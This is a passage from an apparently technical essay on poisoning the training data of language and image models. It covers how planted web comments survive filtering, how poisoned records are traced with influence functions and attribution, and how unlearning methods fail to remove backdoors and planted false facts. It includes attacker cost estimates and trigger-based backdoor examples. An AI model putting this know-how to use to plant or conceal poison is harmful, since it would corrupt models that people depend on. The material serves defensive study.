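$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. The program that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all three.

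The filters removed more than 94% of the poisoned pages, but they would have removed most of them anyway, since only 7.2% survived with their original comments in place. Graf and colleagues found that the planted text had no significant effect on whether a page survived. The filters judge a page as a whole, and one comment hardly changes it. A page on which the researchers had planted the claim that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic. Deduplication made no difference. Having GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, did not help the attacker much.

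At this rate, an attacker would have to look through about 190,000 web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. This estimate probably understates the work, because it treats every page with a comment system as open. In a larger count by the same researchers, only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to look through about 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments, and spam protection would block some of them. Dolma 3 is also only one pipeline, and a company's private filters may be stricter.

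Advertisements turned out to be useless for this attack. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl saves each page before the advertisements load. The crawler excludes them unintentionally, without checking whether their content is true.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, an artificial trigger word in 6.7%, and plain claims that one product was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting thus defends well against strange strings but poorly against false statements. It also rewords the surviving statements, so a later search for the attacker's original sentences would miss them.

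The researchers tested whether such comments would affect a model by training small models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on data that contained claims favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poison that made up 0.001% of the training tokens raised the largest model's preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 63.7% of test comparisons. After post-training on clean data, the difference from an unpoisoned model was only 2.3 percentage points. Comments without labels such as "User" or "Q" are the hardest to filter out. In a test with more poison, they worked nearly as well as labelled comments at first, but after post-training they had no measurable effect on the largest model. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the models are small, and a mild preference between two companies is different from a false fact.

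### A filter that is 99% accurate

Suppose the developer has a far better filter than any of these. It flags 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. Applied to the orvalin corpus, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | About 248 | 2 or 3 |
| 99,999,750 innocent documents | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

Almost everything it flags is innocent, because innocent documents are so much more common. If $\pi$ is the share of the corpus that is poisoned, $r$ the share of poison that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of innocent documents that it wrongly flags, then

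$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0000025}{0.99 \times 0.0000025 + 0.001 \times 0.9999975} \approx 0.0025$$

Only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned. One person reading them all at a minute each would need about 1,700 hours. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about 2.5 clean documents per million.

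The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. This would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, which usually matters little, but it would matter more if the wrongly flagged pages were mainly of one kind, such as accurate leaflets about new drugs. Two or three poisoned pages would also remain, and the developer could not tell how many it had missed.

The pharmacist's report makes the search much easier. Suppose 2,000 documents in the corpus mention orvalin, including all 250 false ones. If the developer runs the filter on those alone, it flags about 248 poisoned documents and only about two innocent ones. In practice, the filter would probably do worse, since a false leaflet looks more like a true leaflet than like the rest of the web. Still, one in eight of the documents being searched is now poisoned, compared with one in 400,000 before.

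### Starting from the wrong answer

Training-data attribution takes this idea further by using the model's weights as well as its answer. The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to train the model again without it and see whether the answer changed. For the orvalin corpus this would take 100 million training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect without any retraining:

$$I(d, q) = \nabla \ell(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

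Here $d$ is a training document and $q$ is the question together with the wrong answer. As before, $\nabla \ell$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which shows which way the weights would have to shift to make a given text more likely. If the shift that makes a leaflet more likely also makes the answer "50 mg" more likely, the leaflet gets a high score. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse adjusts the score for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights.

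For a model with a billion weights, $H$ would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers use approximations. Two common ones are EK-FAC and TRAK. A deeper limitation is that the formula estimates the effect of counting a single document slightly more or less in training, while the developer wants to know what would happen without all 250. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that adding up the scores of separate documents does not give the effect of the group. Removing one orvalin page might change almost nothing, because the model would still learn the same dose from the other 249.

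Li and colleagues call this kind of search "poisoning forensics". Shan and colleagues had used a similar name for *Poison Forensics*, their 2022 paper on tracing attacks on neural networks back to the training data.

### Δ-Influence

Ordinary influence scores did badly in Li and colleagues' tests. With EK-FAC, they found only 17% of the Witches' Brew images in CIFAR-10, and more than 99% of the images that it flagged were innocent. Their own method, Δ-Influence, looks at how the scores change when they alter the image that the model got wrong:

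1. Start with one test image that the poisoned model misclassifies, and the wrong label that the model gave it.
2. Use EK-FAC to calculate the influence of every training image on that result.
3. Alter the test image by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and pair it with a random label. Calculate all the influence scores again.
4. For each training image, subtract the old score from the new one.
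5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several other alterations.
6. Flag the training images whose scores fall sharply under nearly all of the alterations.

In symbols, for training image $z_i$, test image $z$ and alteration $g_j$, the change is

$$\Delta_{ij} = I(z_i, g_j(z)) - I(z_i, z)$$

The poisoned training images taught the model to connect the trigger with the wrong label. Altering both breaks this connection, so the influence scores of those images drop each time. The scores of clean images rise or fall inconsistently, so the method flags an image as poisoned only if its score drops under nearly all the alterations.

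For the faint pattern in CIFAR-10, changing only the label found every poisoned image, but just 6% of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing only the picture raised this share to 29% but found only 26% of the poisoned images. The table shows the results with both changes. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the other columns, whose percentages are averages over three runs.

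| Dataset and attack | Images poisoned | Share of poison found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | 3,800 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | 4,300 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,700 |
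| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 900 |

Li and colleagues then deleted the flagged images and retrained from scratch. In all six cases, the attack success rate fell below 5%, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed, even though most of the deleted images had not been poisoned. The next-best detectors achieved this in three of the six cases.

In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, the method found only about 97 of the 500 poisoned images, but deleting them stopped the attack. When the researchers deleted the other 403 instead, the attack still worked every time. Apparently it depended on only a few images with high influence. This isn't true of every attack, since the faint-pattern attack stopped only when they removed nearly all of its images.

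The method works best when it starts from a mistake the model makes after training. When the researchers started from a known poisoned training image instead, they found 8% of the Witches' Brew images in CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. Starting from several mistakes also helps. The researchers planted corner patches in Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, and when they started from one misclassified image, about 49% of the flagged images were poisoned. This rose to 67% with five misclassified images, and using ten gave no further improvement.

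These results are strong for so little starting information, but the conditions were much easier than in the orvalin case. Poison made up at least 0.25% of the CIFAR images, a thousand times the poison's share of the orvalin corpus. For the faint pattern in CIFAR-10, the method wrongly flagged about 6.6% of the clean images. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 6.6 million of 100 million clean documents. Li and colleagues also tested only image classifiers. For text, a developer might reword the question and swap the answer, but it is unclear whether this would produce the same drop in influence.

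### Attribution in language models

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested several attribution methods on a language model with 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They then asked the model about a fact in new wording and ranked the training documents by their influence on the answer.

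TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when only one document taught each fact, but when 50 differently worded documents taught the same fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared in its top 50. The same change lowered EK-FAC's figure from 70% to 45%. The orvalin developer faces this harder case, because its 250 pages all teach the same dose in different words. When the researchers also added documents that resembled the question but did not contain the answer, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

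Part of the trouble comes from the loss itself. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, the slope of the usual loss contains a factor of $1-p$:

$$\nabla \ell = (1-p)\,\nabla \ell_{\text{odds}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Once the model has learned to predict "50 mg" with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.01. The words that caused the error then contribute almost nothing to the page's score, and averaging over the hundreds of other words dilutes their contribution further. The false dose therefore becomes harder to trace as the model learns it better.

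Yu and colleagues used $\ell_{\text{odds}}$ in place of the usual loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the simplest method's share rose from 1% to 100%.

The fix also helped on an existing benchmark, where the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With EK-FAC, the best of the methods, the fix increased the resulting loss of factual accuracy from 30% to 46%. But all the tests used one-token answers, and nobody knows in advance how many tokens per document to average. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout on the invented facts, because each fact's distinctive names also appeared in the question.

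Deleting whole documents may also be a mistake. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment from *IF-GUIDE* (2025), in which Coalson and colleagues scored training documents for their influence on toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Nobody had planted the toxic text, so this was contamination rather than deliberate poisoning. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many high scores came from common function words or from a few odd words in harmless documents. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

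The computation required is another obstacle. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports computing influence scores for a summarisation model with 400 million weights in under an hour on one graphics processor. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces bad outputs, including planted false facts, in fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Its method needs only one backward pass per training example, the step that calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's error. Training also needs a backward pass for each example, so scoring an entire pretraining corpus this way would take roughly as much computation as training on it once.

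There are ways to reduce the computation needed to calculate influence. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) calculates it only for chosen parts of a model. In measurements on models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the computation grew roughly in proportion to the model's size. But the paper confirmed its results by retraining only on models of up to 160 million weights, because retraining larger ones was too expensive. A developer could also use keyword search to make a shortlist and calculate influence for those documents alone. For orvalin, this would mean scoring 2,000 documents instead of 100 million.

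A shortlist fails if the responsible documents don't contain the words in the answer. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one set of ten poisoned examples contained seven different years. The models trained on it produced 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their output were not in the poisoned examples. Searching the training data for one of the years in the output would usually miss the poisoned examples. Matlin and colleagues also note that in studies of real facts, influential documents often support an answer without stating it. A model might give "50 mg" partly because many other drugs come in 50 mg tablets.

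### Copies and missing records

Even a successful search may find only some of the bad text. If somebody translates a false drug leaflet into Spanish, a search for the English sentence will miss the translation, and a search for the drug's name may miss it too because the spelling can differ. Summaries and paraphrases cause the same problem. A poisoned model can add more versions when people publish its answers.

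Datasets can also stay in use after they are withdrawn. Researchers routinely build new datasets by selecting, relabelling or merging parts of older ones, and the new datasets keep the errors when the originals disappear. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan documented that copies and derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two large collections of images of people, stayed in use after their creators had withdrawn the originals. If a medical dataset had included shortened versions of 40 of the 250 orvalin pages, deleting the original pages would leave those 40 versions in place.

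Attribution has stricter requirements than a text search. It needs the model's weights and the training text exactly as it was after filtering and rewriting. A developer that kept only a list of web addresses can't recreate that text, because the content at those addresses changes, as Carlini and colleagues found with images.

Organizations that use someone else's model have a harder time finding bad records, because many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. A hospital that downloads such a model can calculate gradients for a wrong answer, but it has no pretraining documents to compare them with. It can search only the data it used for its own fine-tuning. Publishing the training data would help these users, but it would also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can run a published filter privately and revise the poison until it passes.

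### When isolation works

Some bad records are easy to isolate because they contain a distinctive string, such as "vegetative electron microscopy" or a trigger made of random characters. The drug name "orvalin" is nearly as useful. One person could read all 2,000 documents that mention it in about a week and would find every false leaflet that uses the name, but would miss leaflets that use only the drug's chemical name.

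Bad records are also simple to search for when their source is known. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a group that studies online disinformation, found the network's content in Common Crawl. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi compiled a list of 306 of the network's domains and checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against it, which took 1,482 hours of processor time. At that speed, one processor could check the orvalin corpus in about five hours. The check would miss copies on other websites or on domains missing from the list, but it doesn't require judging whether each article is true.

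Developers can prepare for such searches by recording where each piece of text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page and comparing successive copies of each page to identify newly added comments. A developer with these records could later remove every comment from a suspicious period without deleting the articles.

The same applies to data that arrives in batches. Suppose a contractor supplied 1,000 fine-tuning examples and the developer logged which ones they were. If the developer later learns that someone at the contractor poisoned ten of them, it can delete all 1,000 and ask for replacements without having to work out which ten were bad.

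## If every bad record is known, can its effect be subtracted from the model?

Suppose the search finds all 250 orvalin pages, so $\alpha = 1$. The developer could retrain from scratch on the remaining documents, but removing the effect of those pages from the existing model would take much less compute. Such removal is possible for some simple models.

### Where subtraction works

Consider a model with one weight, $y = wa$, which predicts a number $y$ from a number $a$. The least-squares fit is the value of $w$ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

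$$w = \frac{\sum_i a_i y_i}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

A program only has to keep the two sums. With three clean records $(a, y)$, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a poisoned one, (1, 11), the sums are 25 and 15, so $w$ is about 1.67. To remove the poisoned record, the program subtracts 1 × 11 from the first sum and 1² from the second. Both sums are now 14, so $w = 1$, exactly what a new fit to the three clean records would give. The subtraction would be just as quick with a billion records. With more weights, the program keeps more sums, but the method is the same.

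This works because each record adds its own terms to the sums, regardless of the other records or their order. Neural networks have no such sums, because each training update depends on all the earlier ones.

### Estimating the change with a Hessian

For other models, a formula called a Newton step estimates where the weights would be if a record had been absent:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(w; z)$$

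Here $z$ is the deleted record and $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining records. At the end of training, the gradient of the loss on the bad record cancels the summed gradients of all the others. Without that record, the weights that minimize the loss are different, and the Hessian is used to estimate how far they are from the current ones.

In the one-weight example, with a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for the poisoned record is 1.67 − 11 = −9.33 and $H$ is 14. The formula gives 1.67 − 9.33/14 = 1, which is exact because the loss is a parabola. Influence functions, which the developer may have used to find the pages, use nearly the same formula, but with the Hessian for all the records. In this example that Hessian is 15, so the result is 1.04.

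*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method into machine learning, gives the conditions under which it matches retraining. The loss must have a single lowest point, and training must have reached it. In tests on handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss agreed well with the real ones. For the neural network tested, however, the "real" changes came from deleting a record and training the existing model for another 30,000 steps, rather than starting again from fresh weights.

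Deep networks don't meet either condition. They usually have more weights than they need to fit their data, so many different settings fit equally well. Moving between these settings doesn't change the loss, so the Hessian has no curvature in some directions and therefore no inverse. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports this problem even in a small network trained on Iris, a classic set of flower measurements. The usual workaround is damping, which adds a small constant (0.001 in this case) to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible.

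Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the formula and real retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- The formula describes further training from the current weights, while retraining starts from new ones.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the current weights.
- Developers usually stop training before it reaches the lowest point.

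The other two parts came from treating a curved function as straight and from approximating the inverse. In most networks they were at least ten times smaller, so a more accurate inverse would hardly help.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead estimate well how the model would change if it stopped fitting one record but kept its other predictions about the same. These estimates are still useful for finding bad records, since a search only needs a roughly correct ranking. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such rankings by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of text. The highly ranked examples were relevant on average, though they didn't always contain the property in question.

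Subtracting the bad records' effect would require knowing how far, and in which direction, they moved each weight, and estimates of this are too unstable. *f-INE* (2025) shows that several common influence scores change when the same training data is shuffled. Removing a record with a high score and retraining may therefore not change the model as predicted.

### An example with two weights

A slightly larger model shows why the starting weights matter so much:

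$$y = w_1 a + w_2 t$$

Here $a$ represents the ordinary content of an input, and $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The clean records $(a, t, y)$ are (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 3). The poisoned record is (1, 1, 11). Training fits all four perfectly with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 10$, so the model returns $a$ for every ordinary input and adds 10 whenever the trigger is present.

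The developer deletes the poisoned record and trains the model further on the other three. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2} = (w_1 a + w_2 t - y)\,t$$

Every clean record has $t = 0$, so this slope is zero no matter how large $w_2$ is. Further training therefore never moves $w_2$ from 10. If the developer instead retrains with both weights starting at zero, $w_1$ rises to 1 and $w_2$ stays at 0. Both models fit the clean records perfectly, and no test without the trigger distinguishes them.

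Every value of $w_2$ fits the clean records equally well. Bae and colleagues point out that for a loss of this shape, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point. It moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but stays at (1, 10) if it starts there. Real networks start from small random numbers, so a retrained one might end with $w_2$ at 0.02 and respond very slightly to the trigger.

The Newton step also fails. The model fits the poisoned record perfectly, so the record's error is zero, its gradient is zero, and the formula gives no change. Running sums work better because the program recalculates the weights after subtracting the record. The remaining sums determine that $w_1$ is 1 but don't determine $w_2$, which the usual rule of choosing the smallest weights that fit sets to 0.

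Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and this does eventually remove the trigger. If each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 0.00001, then after $n$ steps

$$w_2 = 10\,(1 - 0.00001)^n$$

It takes about 69,000 steps for $w_2$ to halve and about 460,000 for it to fall to 0.1.

Further training on clean data can easily correct poisoning that makes this model wrong about clean data. If the bad record had been (1, 0, 11), without a trigger, it would have raised $w_1$ to 1.67. The model would then get all three clean records wrong, and further training on them would bring $w_1$ back to 1.

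The example is extreme because the clean records have no effect on $w_2$. In a deep network, the weights that respond to a trigger usually also affect the output on clean inputs, so training on clean records changes them somewhat.

### The main unlearning methods

The simplest method is continued descent, which is clean fine-tuning on the original dataset without the deleted records. The idea is that removing a few records hardly moves the lowest point of the loss, so a little more training should reach it. A variant called noisy descent adds a little random noise to each step.

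Gradient ascent trains on the bad records with the sign reversed, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting them:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t; B_t)$$

Here the batch $B_t$ contains only bad records. An early version stored the updates from the original training and reversed those that involved the bad records. Storing the updates takes far too much memory for a large model, so current versions calculate new gradients from the finished model.

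In the two-weight model, suppose training stopped slightly early, with $w_2$ at 9.99. Ascent increases the small error on the poisoned record by lowering both weights equally. By the time $w_2$ reaches 0, $w_1$ is about −9, and the model outputs −27 instead of 3 for the third clean record. Training on clean data would then repair $w_1$. But nothing in the method stops $w_2$ at 0, and the developer would need a retrained model to know that 0 is the right value.

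The damage can be just as severe in a real network. *UNO* (2025) describes using gradient ascent to make an image generator forget the handwritten digit 1. After 49 steps at a fairly high learning rate, the generator had forgotten the other nine digits too. NegGrad+ is designed to limit such damage by combining ascent on the bad records with descent on the rest.

Another approach retrains only the last few layers of the network. EUk first resets those layers to fresh starting weights. CFk, a milder version, trains them further without resetting them. Both methods leave the earlier layers as they are, so they can't undo any changes the poison made there.

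SCRUB trains a copy of the poisoned model to match the original's output probabilities on the remaining records and to differ from them on the bad ones.

Selective synaptic dampening, or SSD, shrinks the weights that matter unusually much for the bad records. It measures importance with the Fisher information, which is roughly how sensitive the model's predictions are to a given weight. If $I_{\text{bad},i}$ is the importance of weight $i$ for the bad records and $I_{\text{all},i}$ its importance for the whole dataset, the rule is

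$$w_i \rightarrow \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_{\text{all},i}}{I_{\text{bad},i}},\,1\right) w_i \quad \text{if } I_{\text{bad},i} > c\, I_{\text{all},i}$$

The developer chooses the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. With suitable values, this method would repair the two-weight model, because $w_2$ matters only for the poisoned record. It works less well when the poison's effect is spread over weights the model also needs for other purposes.

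### Eight methods and a complete list of the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these eight methods, giving each one every poisoned record and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. That computing budget is generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large language model is still a lot of money.

They used two models. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The other was a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned for 10 epochs to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They averaged most results over eight runs for images and five for text. They planted four kinds of poison:

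- **Targeted poison.** They used Witches' Brew to make ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen image.
- **A backdoor.** They gave false labels to the 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney", so that GPT-2 would misjudge new reviews with that word.
- **Accuracy-lowering poison.** They altered 750, 1,000 or 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to make ResNet-18 worse at everything.
- **Random noise.** They added faint noise to some of the training examples. This does no noticeable harm, but they could later check whether the model still carried a trace of it.

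None of the methods removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining. Gradient ascent had some effect against the targeted poison in ResNet-18, but test accuracy fell by well over 10%. Continued descent kept accuracy high but typically left both the targeted poison and the noise in place. No method removed the backdoor from GPT-2. Resetting the last layers left GPT-2 unable to produce any correct labels, probably because one epoch was too short to restore its ability to write text.

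The table gives results for ResNet-18 with 750 poisoned images and ten epochs of unlearning. The first column of figures is test accuracy after the accuracy-lowering poison. The other two columns come from the separate experiment with noise, which uses a detector that wrongly flags 1% of noise patterns the model has never seen. If unlearning leaves no trace of the noise patterns used in training, the detector should flag 1% of those too. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

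| Model | Accuracy after accuracy-lowering poison | Noise patterns detected | Accuracy in the noise experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before repair | 81.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% | 1% (expected) | 89.9% |
| Continued descent | 87.7% | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Noisy descent | 10% | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 2.4% | 85.0% |
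| EUk | 49.9% | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| CFk | 71.2% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | – | – |

Continued descent repaired most of the damage from the accuracy-lowering poison. It recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images. With 1,250, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, about 87% of the way to the retrained model. As in the two-weight example, this is probably because the poison makes the model misclassify ordinary images, so training on ordinary images can correct it.

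SCRUB also did better than the paper's summary suggests. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, it recovered about half of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and nearly three-quarters with 1,250, though they write that it completely fails against this poison. But EUk and CFk made the model worse than before the repair. Three methods reduced its accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

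More computation might have improved some of these results. For noisy descent, extra steps generally removed more of the noise, though in GPT-2 they also lowered test accuracy by about 10%. Weight decay would have been too slow to be practical. With the settings listed for continued descent, a weight that gets no gradient from clean images shrinks by about 0.0005% per step. At a typical batch size of 128, ten epochs take fewer than 4,000 steps, so the weight would lose only about 2% of its value.

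The poison in these experiments was stronger than most. The researchers used optimisation to design the image attacks and put no limit on how much the accuracy-lowering attack could alter each image, which they admit may be unrealistic. Even so, the targeted attack worked on only about 30% of the images they tried, and they could test unlearning only on those. The experiments are good evidence that a complete list of the poisoned records doesn't guarantee a repair, but they don't measure how often unlearning would fail against real attacks. The researchers also poisoned GPT-2 only during fine-tuning, so the results don't show what happens to a false fact learned in pretraining.

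### Why the usual check missed the failures

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership inference test, which predicts whether a record was in the training data. The standard version classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is low. An unlearning method passes if the test can't pick out the deleted records afterward.

Most of the eight methods did well on this test. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues ran it on the poisoned ResNet-18 before any unlearning, it barely detected the records there either, and did no better than chance at low rates of false alarms. A test that can't detect the records in a model trained on them can't show that unlearning removed them. More sensitive versions require training hundreds of models for comparison.

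The noise poison is a cheaper and more sensitive check. The researchers stored the noise pattern $\xi$ that they had added to each training image. After training, they took the original image without the noise and calculated $g$, the slope of the model's loss with respect to each pixel. They then measured how far the two lined up:

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

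The numerator is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of $g$ and $\xi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise strength. For a model not trained on the noise, $I$ varies randomly around zero. In one run, the average $I$ was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy descent, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. The calculation takes about half a minute for ResNet-18 and a minute for GPT-2.

A trace of harmless noise matters for privacy, but a developer trying to correct the dose a model states for orvalin might reasonably ignore it if the model gave the right dose.

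Developers may also check whether a language model can still reproduce the deleted text, but this is a poor test for poison. *Position* (2026) points out that attackers design poison to cause a behaviour and don't need the model to memorise it. A model could be unable to reproduce any of the 250 pages word for word and still give the false dose.

### Two explanations, and the evidence for them

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning fails. The first is that poison may move the weights further than ordinary records do, so an unlearning method runs out of computation before it can move them back. They tested this by training logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point, on image features from a clean ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned images changed the classifier's weights much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

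The second reason is that poison may move the weights at right angles to any direction in which clean data pulls them, as it does with $w_2$ in the two-weight example. The researchers tested this with linear regression on 10,000 artificial records of 1,000 numbers each. Only the first 50 numbers varied much from record to record. The other 950 had one ten-thousandth of the variance, so clean records pulled on the corresponding weights about 10,000 times more weakly.

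In one experiment, researchers trained a model on data that included 1,000 poisoned records, then continued training it on clean data. They compared the direction of each clean training step with the direction from the poisoned model's weights to those of a model retrained without the poisoned records. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so each step brought the weights little closer to the retrained model's. As a control, they repeated the comparison for 3,200 random clean records, whose removal required the weights to move equally far.

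This fits the two-weight example but is weak evidence about deep networks. A linear model has a single best solution, so clean training would eventually reach it, while a deep network may settle permanently in a different solution. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not measure these directions in ResNet-18 or GPT-2.

The explanation also fits poorly with the ResNet-18 results. The linear test used accuracy-lowering poison, which continued descent largely repaired in ResNet-18. If steps on clean data were at right angles to the repair in that network, continued descent should have achieved very little. The explanation is more plausible for backdoors and targeted poison, where clean data doesn't push the model to change, but the researchers didn't test it on those.

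### When the clean model contains something new

Removing everything the bad records taught the model might still not produce the model that retraining would, because bad records can also prevent a model from learning something. If the false orvalin pages contradicted a real rule, such as a lower dose for people with kidney disease, the poisoned model might never have learned that rule, and the rule would still be missing from its weights after the false claims were removed.

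Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* that this can happen however small the deleted share is. They construct a dataset in which one simple clue predicts the label in every record. A second, more complicated pattern also predicts the label in the large group of records that stays, but predicts the opposite label in the small group that the developer will delete. They scale the numbers so that the second pattern's effects in the two groups cancel out, and a model trained on all the data learns only the simple clue. A model retrained without the small group relies almost entirely on the second pattern.

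They then work out what two unlearning methods would do to the first model. One trains on the deleted records with random labels, and adding further training on the remaining records doesn't rescue it. If the deleted group is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the ratio between the strength of the simple clue and that of the new pattern settles at

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this ratio is about 50, while in the retrained model it falls towards zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but when the simple clue is strong enough, doing so takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

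The construction is artificial, but Dolgova and colleagues found a similar gap in real networks. They trained a small image model on CIFAR-100, then used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues had not tested most of these methods. Most of the eight did well on the standard tests, but none closely reproduced the internal features of a retrained model.

The difference showed when the researchers froze everything except each model's final layer and trained a new one to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy. Seven of the eight unlearned models scored between 75.5% and 85.6%. The eighth matched the original model's 89.7%, but its features had hardly changed. For one of the weaker methods, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that their absence had caused the loss.

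The researchers deleted a fifth of the data in this experiment, and none of the data was poisoned. Removing 250 documents from 100 million would probably change far fewer features. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the tests after any later post-training, because hidden differences between a repaired model and a retrained one may then begin to affect the repaired model's answers.

### False facts in an 8-billion-weight model

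The closest test on a larger language model is *RESTOR* (2024), which is also more like the orvalin case than image classification is. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues taught Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, false facts about 50 famous people. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person, and each fact appeared about 60 times. In some versions, they mixed in correct facts about unrelated subjects. They then gave the unlearning methods all the passages, but no documents with the right answers.

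The original model answered 65.8% of the questions about these people correctly. Training on the false passages mixed with the most unrelated material reduced this to 44.5%. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 38.0%. A second method, which pushes the model's output probabilities away from those of the corrupted model, left it at 44.7%. A third, negative preference optimisation (NPO), raised it to 63.9%, almost back to the original level.

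NPO also makes the bad text less likely, but it pushes less and less hard as it succeeds. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a token of the bad text, divided by the probability that the corrupted model gave it. The loss for that token is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The slope of this loss with respect to the logarithm of the token's probability is $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. It equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and falls towards 0 as the token becomes less likely. With gradient ascent the corresponding slope stays at 1, so it keeps pushing after the false fact has gone and damages other knowledge.

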